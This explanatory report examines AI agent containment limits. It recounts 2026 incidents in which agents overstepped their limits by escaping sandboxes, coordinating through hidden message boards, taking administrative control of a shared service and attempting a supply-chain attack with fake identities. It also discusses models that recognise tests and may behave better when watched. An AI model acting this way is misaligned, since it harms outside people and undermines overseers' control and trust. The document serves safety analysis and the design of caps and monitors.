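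A group of n agents with a limit of b tokens each can use up to n × b tokens on a task if the agents can pool their work. AISI found that no model could complete its 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Twelve agents with 2.5 million tokens each would have 30 million in total, although they would use some on messages and duplicated work. METR thinks that the group of agents it studied reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It could not determine how much the coordination helped overall, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period.

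The isolation had shown signs of weakness for two months. OpenAI's technical report dates the first attempt to break into the shared service to 8 May, when an agent needed files from the internet and could not reach them. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had got through. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, after agents had taken administrative control of the service, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within two days, agents were exchanging messages by a new method and had reached the internet through a different flaw.

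OpenAI had repaired each weakness it found, but the isolation still depended on agents not finding another. Greater general ability may not fully explain the agents' success. OpenAI says the agents that created the July message board had trained while an earlier one was in use, so they may have learned to look for one. The main model involved was also "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so a developer who reviewed limits only when installing a larger model might not have reviewed them.

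The agents' willingness to join the attack also mattered. METR found that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. These agents were atypical because they had already found the board and stayed. The share was far lower among all the agents OpenAI launched, at most 3.5% if there were at least 20,000.

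### A permission that earlier agents had not misused

In AISI's own incident that July, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools while attacking a simulated network, so the incident involved no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

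In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

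Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, as did one of the 35 with Sol (3%), which included all of Sol's actions. These rates are a poor guide to the models' general tendencies. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used accounts and material it had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in several runs, which led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

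According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI acknowledges that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It now holds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

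Some breaches are weak evidence about the effect of capability. OpenAI's account also covers tests by Irregular, whose staff told agents they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site through a basic weakness that a less capable agent might well have exploited too.

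### Whether newer models test limits less often

If newer models are less inclined to push against their limits, a limit that holds only because agents can't get past it may be less dangerous than these cases suggest. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is less inclined to do so. The company's launch announcement, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, said that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. AISI, which measured something different, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol.

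OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what is probably the test behind the 48% figure. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the secret in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assigned target. Breaking in to get that copy was about as hard as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems. OpenAI counted how often each model mounted a substantial attack on the planted services. The card reports 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning effort, rather than 48%. Astra never mounted such an attack, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

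AISI instead simulated a difficult security test in which the agent seemed to have internet access by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models stood in for the tools and websites, so no attack reached a real system, and the filters that normally block such activity were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack. The system card reports AISI's results for Astra under two versions of the instructions.

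| Setting | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted target outside the task | A substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Warning or access barrier at work | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| 54,218 simulated coding tasks | A flag for serious misconduct | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Simulated internet, AISI's September results | A complete supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
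| Simulated internet, instructions silent about its use | Out-of-scope attack behaviour | Not reported | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| Simulated internet, use explicitly barred | Out-of-scope attack behaviour | Not reported | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

The 29.2% and the 60 of 499 cannot be the same result, since 29.2% of 499 is about 146. AISI announced the 29.2% figure on 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI first published the system card, so it may come from a later set of runs or a different way of counting. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. The smallest number of runs per model that fits both 6.3% and 29.2% is 48, with three attacks by Sol and 14 by Astra. Even with so few runs, two models with the same tendency to attack would rarely differ this much by chance.

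Differences in capability probably explain part of the conflict. AISI's figure for complete supply-chain attacks excludes failed attempts, so Sol's 6.3% may understate how often it tried. But capability cannot explain all of the conflict, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than Sol.

The instructions seem to matter more. Astra attacked internet targets in 12% of runs when AISI's instructions did not mention the internet, and in 0.4% when they ruled it out. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, whereas Sol never asked. But Astra sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated. On this evidence, Astra respects a stated prohibition much more reliably than it infers an unstated one. However, in OpenAI's planted-target test, which was designed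 to test an unstated restriction, Astra respected the restriction every time.

Astra's awareness of being tested makes both results harder to interpret. AISI's figures overstate the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, while OpenAI's figures understate it if Astra behaves well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Apollo therefore did not treat low rates of misconduct in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

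The simulated coding tasks are the closest of these tests to ordinary work. OpenAI replayed past tasks of its own staff, with each model producing the final turn. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking, about half as often for Astra, but it flagged searches for credentials more often. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, argues against drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks. That objection is valid here because everyday tasks seldom give a model both an impossible goal and a way to cheat, as the ExploitGym agents had.

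Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Even if Astra's propensity is therefore half of Sol's, Astra would do more harm overall if its average serious episode did a little over twice as much damage as Sol's. None of the tests here measured that damage, but Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in every run it completed, while Sol never broke in.

### How often limits fail

None of these figures is a general failure rate for limits. Something went wrong in about 8% of AISI's live-internet runs, roughly 130 times the rate at which the monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in simulated coding tasks (about 0.06%). In the AISI runs, testers chose hard problems and switched safeguards off, while the coding tasks were routine work. An organisation that wants a rate for its own agents would need to test them on tasks and instructions like its own.

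It is unclear whether to count the attack on Hugging Face as one failure or 700. The agents shared credentials and followed one another's plans, so treating them as 700 independent trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The total is also uncertain because some failures may have gone unnoticed. AISI found its incident after general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and it is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

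METR's investigation did not try to establish whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI systems they describe as often unreliable to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR says such work would need, including running every model involved in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching training data to see how often it contains similar incidents.

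An agent may be able to cross a limit that has never been breached, and a single breach would prove it. The supplier company could run its agent for a year without an overpayment and still not know whether its $1,000 maximum holds by design. It would learn more from a direct test like Muruaga's, in which an engineer tries to send $1,001 through the payment software.

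## Limits that hold however capable the agent is

An agent that obeys the supplier company's $1,000 maximum can still send $50,000 to the wrong people in one task. The company could limit the total directly by giving the agent a separate bank account with no overdraft and topping it up to $2,000 each morning. At most $2,000 could then leave the account in a day, however many payments the agent makes or tasks it runs.

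### The case for a low ceiling

The harm an agent reaches never exceeds the harm ceiling of its limit, so R(A, L) ≤ C(L) for every agent A. If the company can accept a loss of C(L), and the limit holds by design, it does not need to know anything about A. Even a very skilful agent that pursues a harmful aim in every task, and hid this during tests, cannot cause a loss greater than C(L), so the company can change its model every month without testing for this harm again.

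In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume an arbitrarily intelligent system that wants to escape its operators' control, because they don't know how powerful AI will become or how easily it could manipulate people. A design that is safe on that assumption is also safe for weaker systems, so nobody has to forecast capability.

This argument covers only limits that hold, so the breaches of 2026, in which the limits failed, don't refute it. But they give a company a reason to prefer limits with few parts that can fail. The $2,000 limit depends on one balance that a bank keeps, whereas isolating a computer on a network depends on every program the agent can reach.

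### Caps on assets within reach

The separate account caps the assets the agent can reach. Xiao and colleagues found that losses from smart contracts depended mainly on how much money each contract held, which suggests that such caps matter a great deal. The same method works for data, because an agent that can open only the supplier records it needs today can leak only those.

The cap works only if the agent cannot top up the account or borrow against it, and if somebody checks where the money goes. If a fraud runs for 30 days before anyone notices, the company loses up to $60,000. That is far less than losing $50,000 on every task in those 30 days, but 30 times the $2,000 the company had in mind. To cap the total as well as the daily rate, the company could require a person to review past payments before each top-up.

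A cap also has to leave room for ordinary business. Suppose the agent pays out $1,500 on most days and $12,000 on the last day of the month. With a $2,000 daily cap, someone has to approve an extra $10,000 every month or suppliers have to wait for their money. With a $12,000 cap, nobody has to intervene, but the agent can lose six times as much on any day. If a company pays out $2 million on a normal day, any practical cap has to be large.

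The separate account doesn't change the agent's email permission, so the agent can still ask a director for a large transfer or the finance team for a bigger top-up. The company could cap total payments from all its accounts, whoever orders them. The director's transfer would then count towards the cap, but so would the payroll.

### Reversible actions and delays

A company can make sure it can undo an action instead of capping the action's size. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they would do. Software blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting matters because people who have to approve everything start to click "approve" by reflex.

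Some ways of undoing damage work however capable the agent is. If the company backs up its records every night and keeps the backups where the agent has no access, it can restore the records whatever the agent did to them. The most it can lose is the work done since the last good backup, plus the cost of restoring the records. But the company has to notice the damage before it deletes that backup.

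A delay gives weaker protection. If payments leave the bank 48 hours after the agent orders them, staff have two days to cancel a bad one, but they must recognise it as bad. Suppose they miss 5% of the older agent's fraudulent payments and 50% of the newer agent's, because the newer agent forges better paperwork. The same delay then lets through ten times as much of the fraud. A delay protects against an agent of any capability only if the check doesn't depend on anything the agent can influence. For example, the bank could release money to a new account only after the supplier confirms the details by telephone, on a number that the company recorded before it had an agent.

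Delays slow the work, which matters little for an invoice due in 30 days but a great deal for a fault in a live system. They also don't help once an irreversible action has taken effect. For example, the company can hold outgoing emails for an hour, but this is no use after a competitor has read a price list.

Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of containment, including an isolated environment for the agent's programs, restrictions on its network access, and a cap on its budget. Each layer also makes the agent less useful. They say the central challenge is finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job.

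### Very narrow output channels

In AI safety research, an Oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions, but a capable one could still do harm by manipulating the people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke model an Oracle that chooses one output from a set, where at least one output, e, would lead someone to release it. They assume that release earns the Oracle its highest possible reward, so a capable Oracle that can choose freely picks e.

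The low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its operators know or strongly suspect to be safe. It would still prefer e, but e is not on the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The design assumes that the Oracle has no other way to affect the world.

The supplier company could treat email in the same way. Software might let the agent send only 32 fixed messages, such as "We have paid your invoice", and only to the address on file for that supplier. The agent could not then write to a director, however persuasive it was. The worst it could do in one email is send the most damaging of the 32 messages to the wrong supplier or at the wrong time. But it could no longer explain an unusual deduction or settle a dispute.

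Operators who want more varied answers than a list of approved messages allows could instead permit any message shorter than K, their estimate of the length of the shortest dangerous message. This is riskier because people can read every message on a list before allowing it, but to set K they have to guess what a very capable system could achieve with a few characters. For example, a 50-bit approval code fits into nine letters and digits.

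Safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust only messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities. The operators could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if they can't check the first half until they have the second, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Similarly, four emails chosen from the company's 32 can form more than a million sequences, which nobody has checked.

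Armstrong and O'Rourke propose finishing each answer before asking for the next, and making sure that the Oracle's only goal is the reward for its current answer. Outside software can't enforce the second condition because it concerns the Oracle's goals, and an attacker's instruction could give an agent a plan that spans several messages. A company that wants a limit that holds for any agent would have to check sequences of messages or cap the number of messages.

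The method suits questions that people can break into parts and check one at a time. It is a poor fit for predictions that can cause what they predict, as when an Oracle predicts that a share will rise and investors then buy it. Some answers are also expensive to judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing an Oracle's choice of research project by also funding a randomly chosen one and comparing the two.

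### Limits on selection

A company can also limit how strongly the agent selects among its options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks those actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q.

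Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a) the harm that a does, which is never negative. Nobody needs to know c. An agent that simply imitated the distribution would do an average harm of

E_γ[c] = the sum of γ(a) × c(a) over all actions

The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q. The remaining probabilities add up to q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Its average harm is

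E_q[c] = the sum of (γ(a)/q) × c(a) over the top actions ≤ E_γ[c]/q

The inequality holds because putting the discarded actions back could only add harm. Picking from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the average harm of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

A more capable agent ranks actions better and so gets more useful results, but the bound doesn't depend on the ranking. It holds even if the agent ranks actions by how much harm they do. In the measure used earlier, a quantilizer can apply at most log2(1/q) bits of selection, which is 4 bits if q is 1/16. In the heavy-tailed illustration, where the average harm was $100, a strong agent with a harmful aim used 20 bits to do $51,200 of harm. If software let that agent only rank the sequences, and then picked one at random from its top sixteenth, the average harm would be about $400, below the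 general bound of $1,600.

The company could use a version of this for email. Software prompts a trusted older model for ten drafts, and the new model chooses which one to send. The chosen draft can't do more harm than all ten combined, so on average it does at most ten times the harm of a random draft. Each draft would have to specify the recipients, or the new model could send a harmless draft to the wrong person.

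*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a similar procedure and doubts that it is worthwhile. A quantilizer becomes more useful than its trusted distribution only by departing from it, which weakens the guarantee. Stronger selection also requires many more drafts. Choosing one of ten drafts gives the company about 3.3 bits of selection, while 10 bits would take about 1,000 drafts for every email sent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build.

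The bound is weak when rare actions are catastrophic. Suppose that human clerks make small errors that cost an average of $1 per batch of invoices. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of what clerks might do then costs at most $100 per batch on average. Suppose also that one batch in a million exposes every supplier's bank details, which costs the company $20 million. This adds $20 per batch to the clerks' average cost. The quantilizer could expose the details in up to one batch in 10,000, which would add $2,000 to its average. Over 1,000 batches a year, the chance of at least one exposure is about 0.1% with the clerks and up to 9.5% with the quantilizer.

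The company would also struggle to discover that the clerks' rate is one in a million. It would need about three million batches without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. If harm is heavy-tailed, much of the average harm comes from events too rare to appear in the company's records, so the company doesn't know the number it is multiplying by 100. A reader points out in a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper bound.

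MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. If a harm requires one particular choice at each of ten steps, and the agent picks from the top 10% each time, the harm can become 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which excludes harms that depend on a combination of choices.

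A quantilizer is less attractive if the company already has an outcome cap. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that if no action can lose more than some amount c, even an agent that always picks the best-looking action can lose no more than c. If the company can tolerate a loss of c, it can therefore use all of the agent's skill, whereas a quantilizer gives up some of that skill by design.

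### Bounded tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that highly capable AI need not be open-ended. Drexler expects most of it to take the form of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines these as systems that deliver bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler argues that if a developer optimizes a system for a bounded task and penalizes resource use and side effects, stronger optimization removes abilities that the task doesn't need. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, he argues, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. He also argues that a system cannot use or pass on information that it never received and cannot infer, and that this applies "to systems of any level of intelligence and competence".

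The argument about boundaries has held up better. Companies now build agents on general models, and McFadyen and colleagues tested the same six models on software, mathematics and medicine. The model that pays suppliers therefore has many abilities it doesn't need for that task, but withholding information still limits it. Drexler presents his measures as options to explore and doesn't claim that any is sufficient.

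Suppose an agent has ten minutes and a million tokens to pay one invoice. Within those limits on time and resources, a more capable agent could write one email that persuades a director to transfer $200,000. An agent whose goal extends no further than the invoice has no reason of its own to do this, though an attacker could give it one. Of the three bounds in the definition of a service (resources, time and results), only the bound on results limits how much damage one decision can do.

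### Low-stakes settings

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano focuses on the damage per decision. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano proposed low-stakes alignment as a simpler problem for researchers to solve first, but a company could also try to create such a situation.

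In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome if all later decisions are good. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions from growing faster than ρ × k × √T. The shortfall is measured against a system that always tries to do what its operators want.

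If one payment can lose at most $1,000 and the latency is ten payments, then ρk is $10,000. Ignoring the formula's constant factor, the shortfall is $1 million over 10,000 payments, an average of $100 per payment, and $10 million over a million payments, an average of $10. The average falls because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. The mathematical guarantee covers only a simpler learning problem than training a neural network, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar result for neural networks.

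Because ρ covers everything the system could output, it is close to a harm ceiling for a single decision. For payments it is $1,000, whichever model the company uses. For email it was already large with the older model, because some possible email would have persuaded the director, even if that model could never have written it. A company that estimated ρ from the older model's worst email would have wrongly classed its email as low-stakes, and would see the mistake when a stronger agent did more damage per decision.

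Speed can also raise the stakes, because k counts decisions rather than days. Suppose the company needs a week to find and correct a fault. If the older agent makes 50 payments in that week and the newer one makes 500, ρk rises from $50,000 to $500,000. But the $2,000 daily cap limits the week's loss to $14,000 at any speed.

Damage can still build up slowly when each action has low stakes. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in many tiny steps that people cannot understand, and retraining corrects only the errors that someone or something can recognise. An agent that diverted $20 a day would stay far below the company's cap but take $7,300 in a year.

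### Harm has to pass through the capped quantity

These limits share a condition: the harm that matters must pass through the quantity being capped. Let X be that quantity and x its cap. If every unit of X can do at most h of harm, and harm by all other routes is at most o, then

C(L) ≤ h × x + o

The company chose x, so it knows its value. The limit holds at any capability only if h and o have known maximums that apply to every agent. For money stolen from the agent's account, h is one dollar of loss per dollar paid out. The table applies this condition to some other harms the supplier company might suffer.

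| Harm | Does the $2,000 account cap it? | What the company could cap instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudster | Yes, per day | |
| A director approves a large transfer after an email | No | The outflow from all company accounts |
| The agent emails bank details to an outsider | No | The messages and recipients the agent can choose |
| A supplier stops deliveries because the agent has not paid | No | The days an invoice can wait before software alerts a person |

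The factor h can also rise with capability. The account limits how much the agent can spend, but a stronger agent may buy something more harmful with the same money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a successful break-in to AISI's simulated network was $168, so $2,000 would pay for about a dozen. If the agent can pay only suppliers already on file, it can't buy computing time from anyone else, and the $2,000 cap comes closer to limiting the harm as well as the spending.

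## Setting limits by measured capability

The company that pays suppliers can cap the money in an account, but it can't similarly cap the damage one email could do. It would also lose a lot of useful work if it set every cap low enough for the most capable agent imaginable. It could instead use an indexed limit, which it resets by a stated rule whenever the agent's measured capability changes.

### The rule for an indexed limit

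Let c be an agent's measured capability and H(c, L) the average harm per task that it does under limit L. The company fixes a target T, the most average harm it will accept, and chooses

L(c) = the loosest limit L for which H(c, L) ≤ T

Ordinary calibration sets L once, so the harm changes with each new model. This method instead adjusts L for each new model to keep the harm at or below T.

Average harm depends on how often the agent acts towards a harmful aim (p), how much harm it then causes (R), and how much it causes by accident (D). A new model may raise one of these and lower another, so the rule does not always call for a tighter L as agents improve.

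There isn't always a single "loosest" limit. A cap of 50 payments of $200 and a cap of ten payments of $1,000 both allow $10,000, but the first allows more payments and the second allows larger ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls one set of powers a reduction of another only if it is no more permissive in any respect, so many pairs of limits can't be ranked. A company can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which number it will change, such as the number of payments per task.

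### Retesting every new model

The most direct way to apply the rule is to test each new model under the existing limit. The supplier company would go through four stages:

1. It runs the new model on everyday invoices to estimate accidental harm.
2. It gives the model a harmful aim and records how much harm the model reaches.
3. It combines these results with its best estimate of p and compares the total with T.
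4. If the total is too high, it tightens the limit and repeats the second stage, because the model may find a different route under the new limit.

A company that buys its models can do this each time it replaces one. A developer has no obvious moment to do it, because training changes a model continuously. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required Anthropic to re-evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. The 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements from further training and better use of the model. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports like the one on Mythos Preview.

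The calendar trigger matters because models can become more dangerous without becoming larger, as may have happened before the July attack on Hugging Face.

Limits also need a safety margin because capability can grow between tests. If capability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, capability can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the next test. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a factor of about 1.6 over three months and 2.4 over six. A developer that tests every six months should therefore choose a limit that would be safe for an agent that can complete tasks 2.4 times as long as the tested agent can.

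OpenAI now reviews its models more often than that. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its training systems, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This test has an advantage over a fixed list of attacks because it gets harder as the models improve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

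### Tying budgets and running time to the time horizon

A company could also set a budget by formula. Suppose it wants to keep the longest cyber task that its agent can reliably complete at the length it was when the company chose the budget. It then needs to know how the time horizon h changes with the token budget b. If h grows in proportion to b^α for any given model, the new budget should be

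b_new = b_old × (h_old / h_new)^(1/α)

where h_old and h_new are the two models' horizons at the old budget.

In AISI's tests, one recent model's horizon rose about sixfold when its budget rose twentyfold from 2.5 million tokens, which makes α about 0.6. Each time the horizon doubles, the company then has to cut the budget to a little under a third of its previous size. After a year at AISI's rate, it would have to cut a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 130,000.

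These figures are only an illustration, because they extrapolate a line from two measurements of one model to well below the smaller of the two budgets. But they suggest that a company would soon have to choose between meeting its target and letting the agent do its ordinary work. The agent needs some minimum number of tokens to read an invoice, and efficiency improvements are unlikely to lower that minimum nearly twentyfold in a year.

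The same approach works for unsupervised running time if the company measures that time by how long the agent's work would take a person. Suppose an employee checks the agent every hour. In that hour, the older agent does what would take a person two hours, while the newer one does what would take 12. If the newer agent is also skilled enough to carry out a scheme that would take a person 12 hours, it could finish one between checks. The employee would have to check every ten minutes to keep the unsupervised work at two hours.

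Developers often have the opposite reason for a cap. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at ExxonMobil, describes an agent system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The engineers limited each component agent's chain of reasoning to about three or four steps because language models were unreliable over longer ones. As models improve, that reason weakens, and the natural response is to raise the cap. A company that sets its caps by reliability would therefore let an agent work unsupervised for longer as its time horizon grew, while a company concerned with deliberate harm would shorten that period.

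### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so when a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to apply a defined set of protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

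OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

A capability threshold is of little use unless the developer has decided what to do when a model crosses it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capability, and that the framework gave too little detail on how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

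On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it tightened its controls without waiting for certainty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an existing rule that monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended this rule to every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as running the monitored models, so tighter controls for stronger agents require considerable extra computing.

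OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and restricted access to it in several ways:

- A small group of testers received the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with wider access for defensive work to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.
- Monitors can pause or stop a customer's task if the agent appears to be doing something unauthorized.

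These measures govern who can use which abilities and under what supervision. OpenAI announced no reduction in the number of tokens or steps an agent may use, though it warned that the monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones. A customer who moves an agent with a budget of a million tokens from Sol to Astra therefore keeps that budget and has to decide whether it is still appropriate.

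Anthropic has used thresholds in a similar way. In May 2025 it announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards also concerned access, including what the model would help with and how Anthropic protected it from theft.

Capability can grow a great deal between two thresholds without requiring any change in safeguards. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch after February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. But the framework's two levels did not require those intermediate changes.

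A developer can also turn the rule round. Instead of choosing limits to suit the agent, it can build only agents that suit the limits it has:

c(L) = the highest capability c for which H(c, L) ≤ T

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes something like this for the whole industry, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one shared measure of capability. A company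 that only buys models can do the same on a small scale by keeping its old model until it has better controls.

### Levels of autonomy and agency

Zheng and colleagues' system is more useful to an ordinary company than thresholds for catastrophic risks, because it applies to any agent. It gives each agent a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed level of autonomy from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for each small task. At A2 the agent only gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but don't approve individual actions, and at A5 they set only policies.

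The capability level sets the highest autonomy the agent may have, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they move down a level and ask again. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

ExxonMobil's drilling-data system has C4 capability but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. A second system, which helps engineers with oil wells, has C3 capability but runs at A2. It can only advise, because mistakes made with equipment down a well are hard to undo.

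The levels determine whether a person must approve an action, but do not set a token budget or a step limit. They also describe only in general terms what an agent does, so two agents at the same level can differ widely in skill. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would probably both count as C4 or higher, yet Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits under the same time limit. The review would protect a company from such a difference only if someone repeated the risk assessment when the model changed.

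Some frameworks use "capability" in a different sense. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, Khoo, Foo and Lee recommend stricter controls for agents with more capabilities, by which they mean kinds of action, such as running code or making payments. Replacing the model behind the supplier-paying agent would not change the kinds of action the agent can take, so it would not by itself call for stricter controls.

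Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to limit agency, which they distinguish from intelligence. They divide it into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone.
- Goal persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

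The proposed method would measure each of these from the model's internal activity while it runs, and adjust that activity until the measurement matched a chosen setting. Regulators could then set a ceiling for all agents and lower limits for sensitive industries.

A limit on persistence might have restrained the OpenAI model that kept looking for a way out of its sandbox. Such a limit would change what the agent tends to do rather than what it can do, so it mainly affects p. However, Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested whether the method works. Harm could still grow under a fixed ceiling on agency, because a more skilful agent with the same persistence gets further before it stops. A regulator concerned with total harm would have to lower the ceiling as skill increased.

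### Authority that depends on current evidence

The schemes above leave a gap between when an agent changes and when someone reviews its limits. Shajari proposes closing this gap by making an agent's authority depend continuously on evidence. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to the current situation. The supplier company's 300 tests of its older model are still a valid record of that model, but they no longer apply once the company installs a new one.

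When evidence stops applying, software identifies the safety claims that depended on it and reduces the agent's authority to match. New evidence can restore that authority, up to a ceiling the owner has set. For example, the company might let a new model only prepare payments for a person to approve until the model has passed the tests, and then let it make up to 50 payments again.

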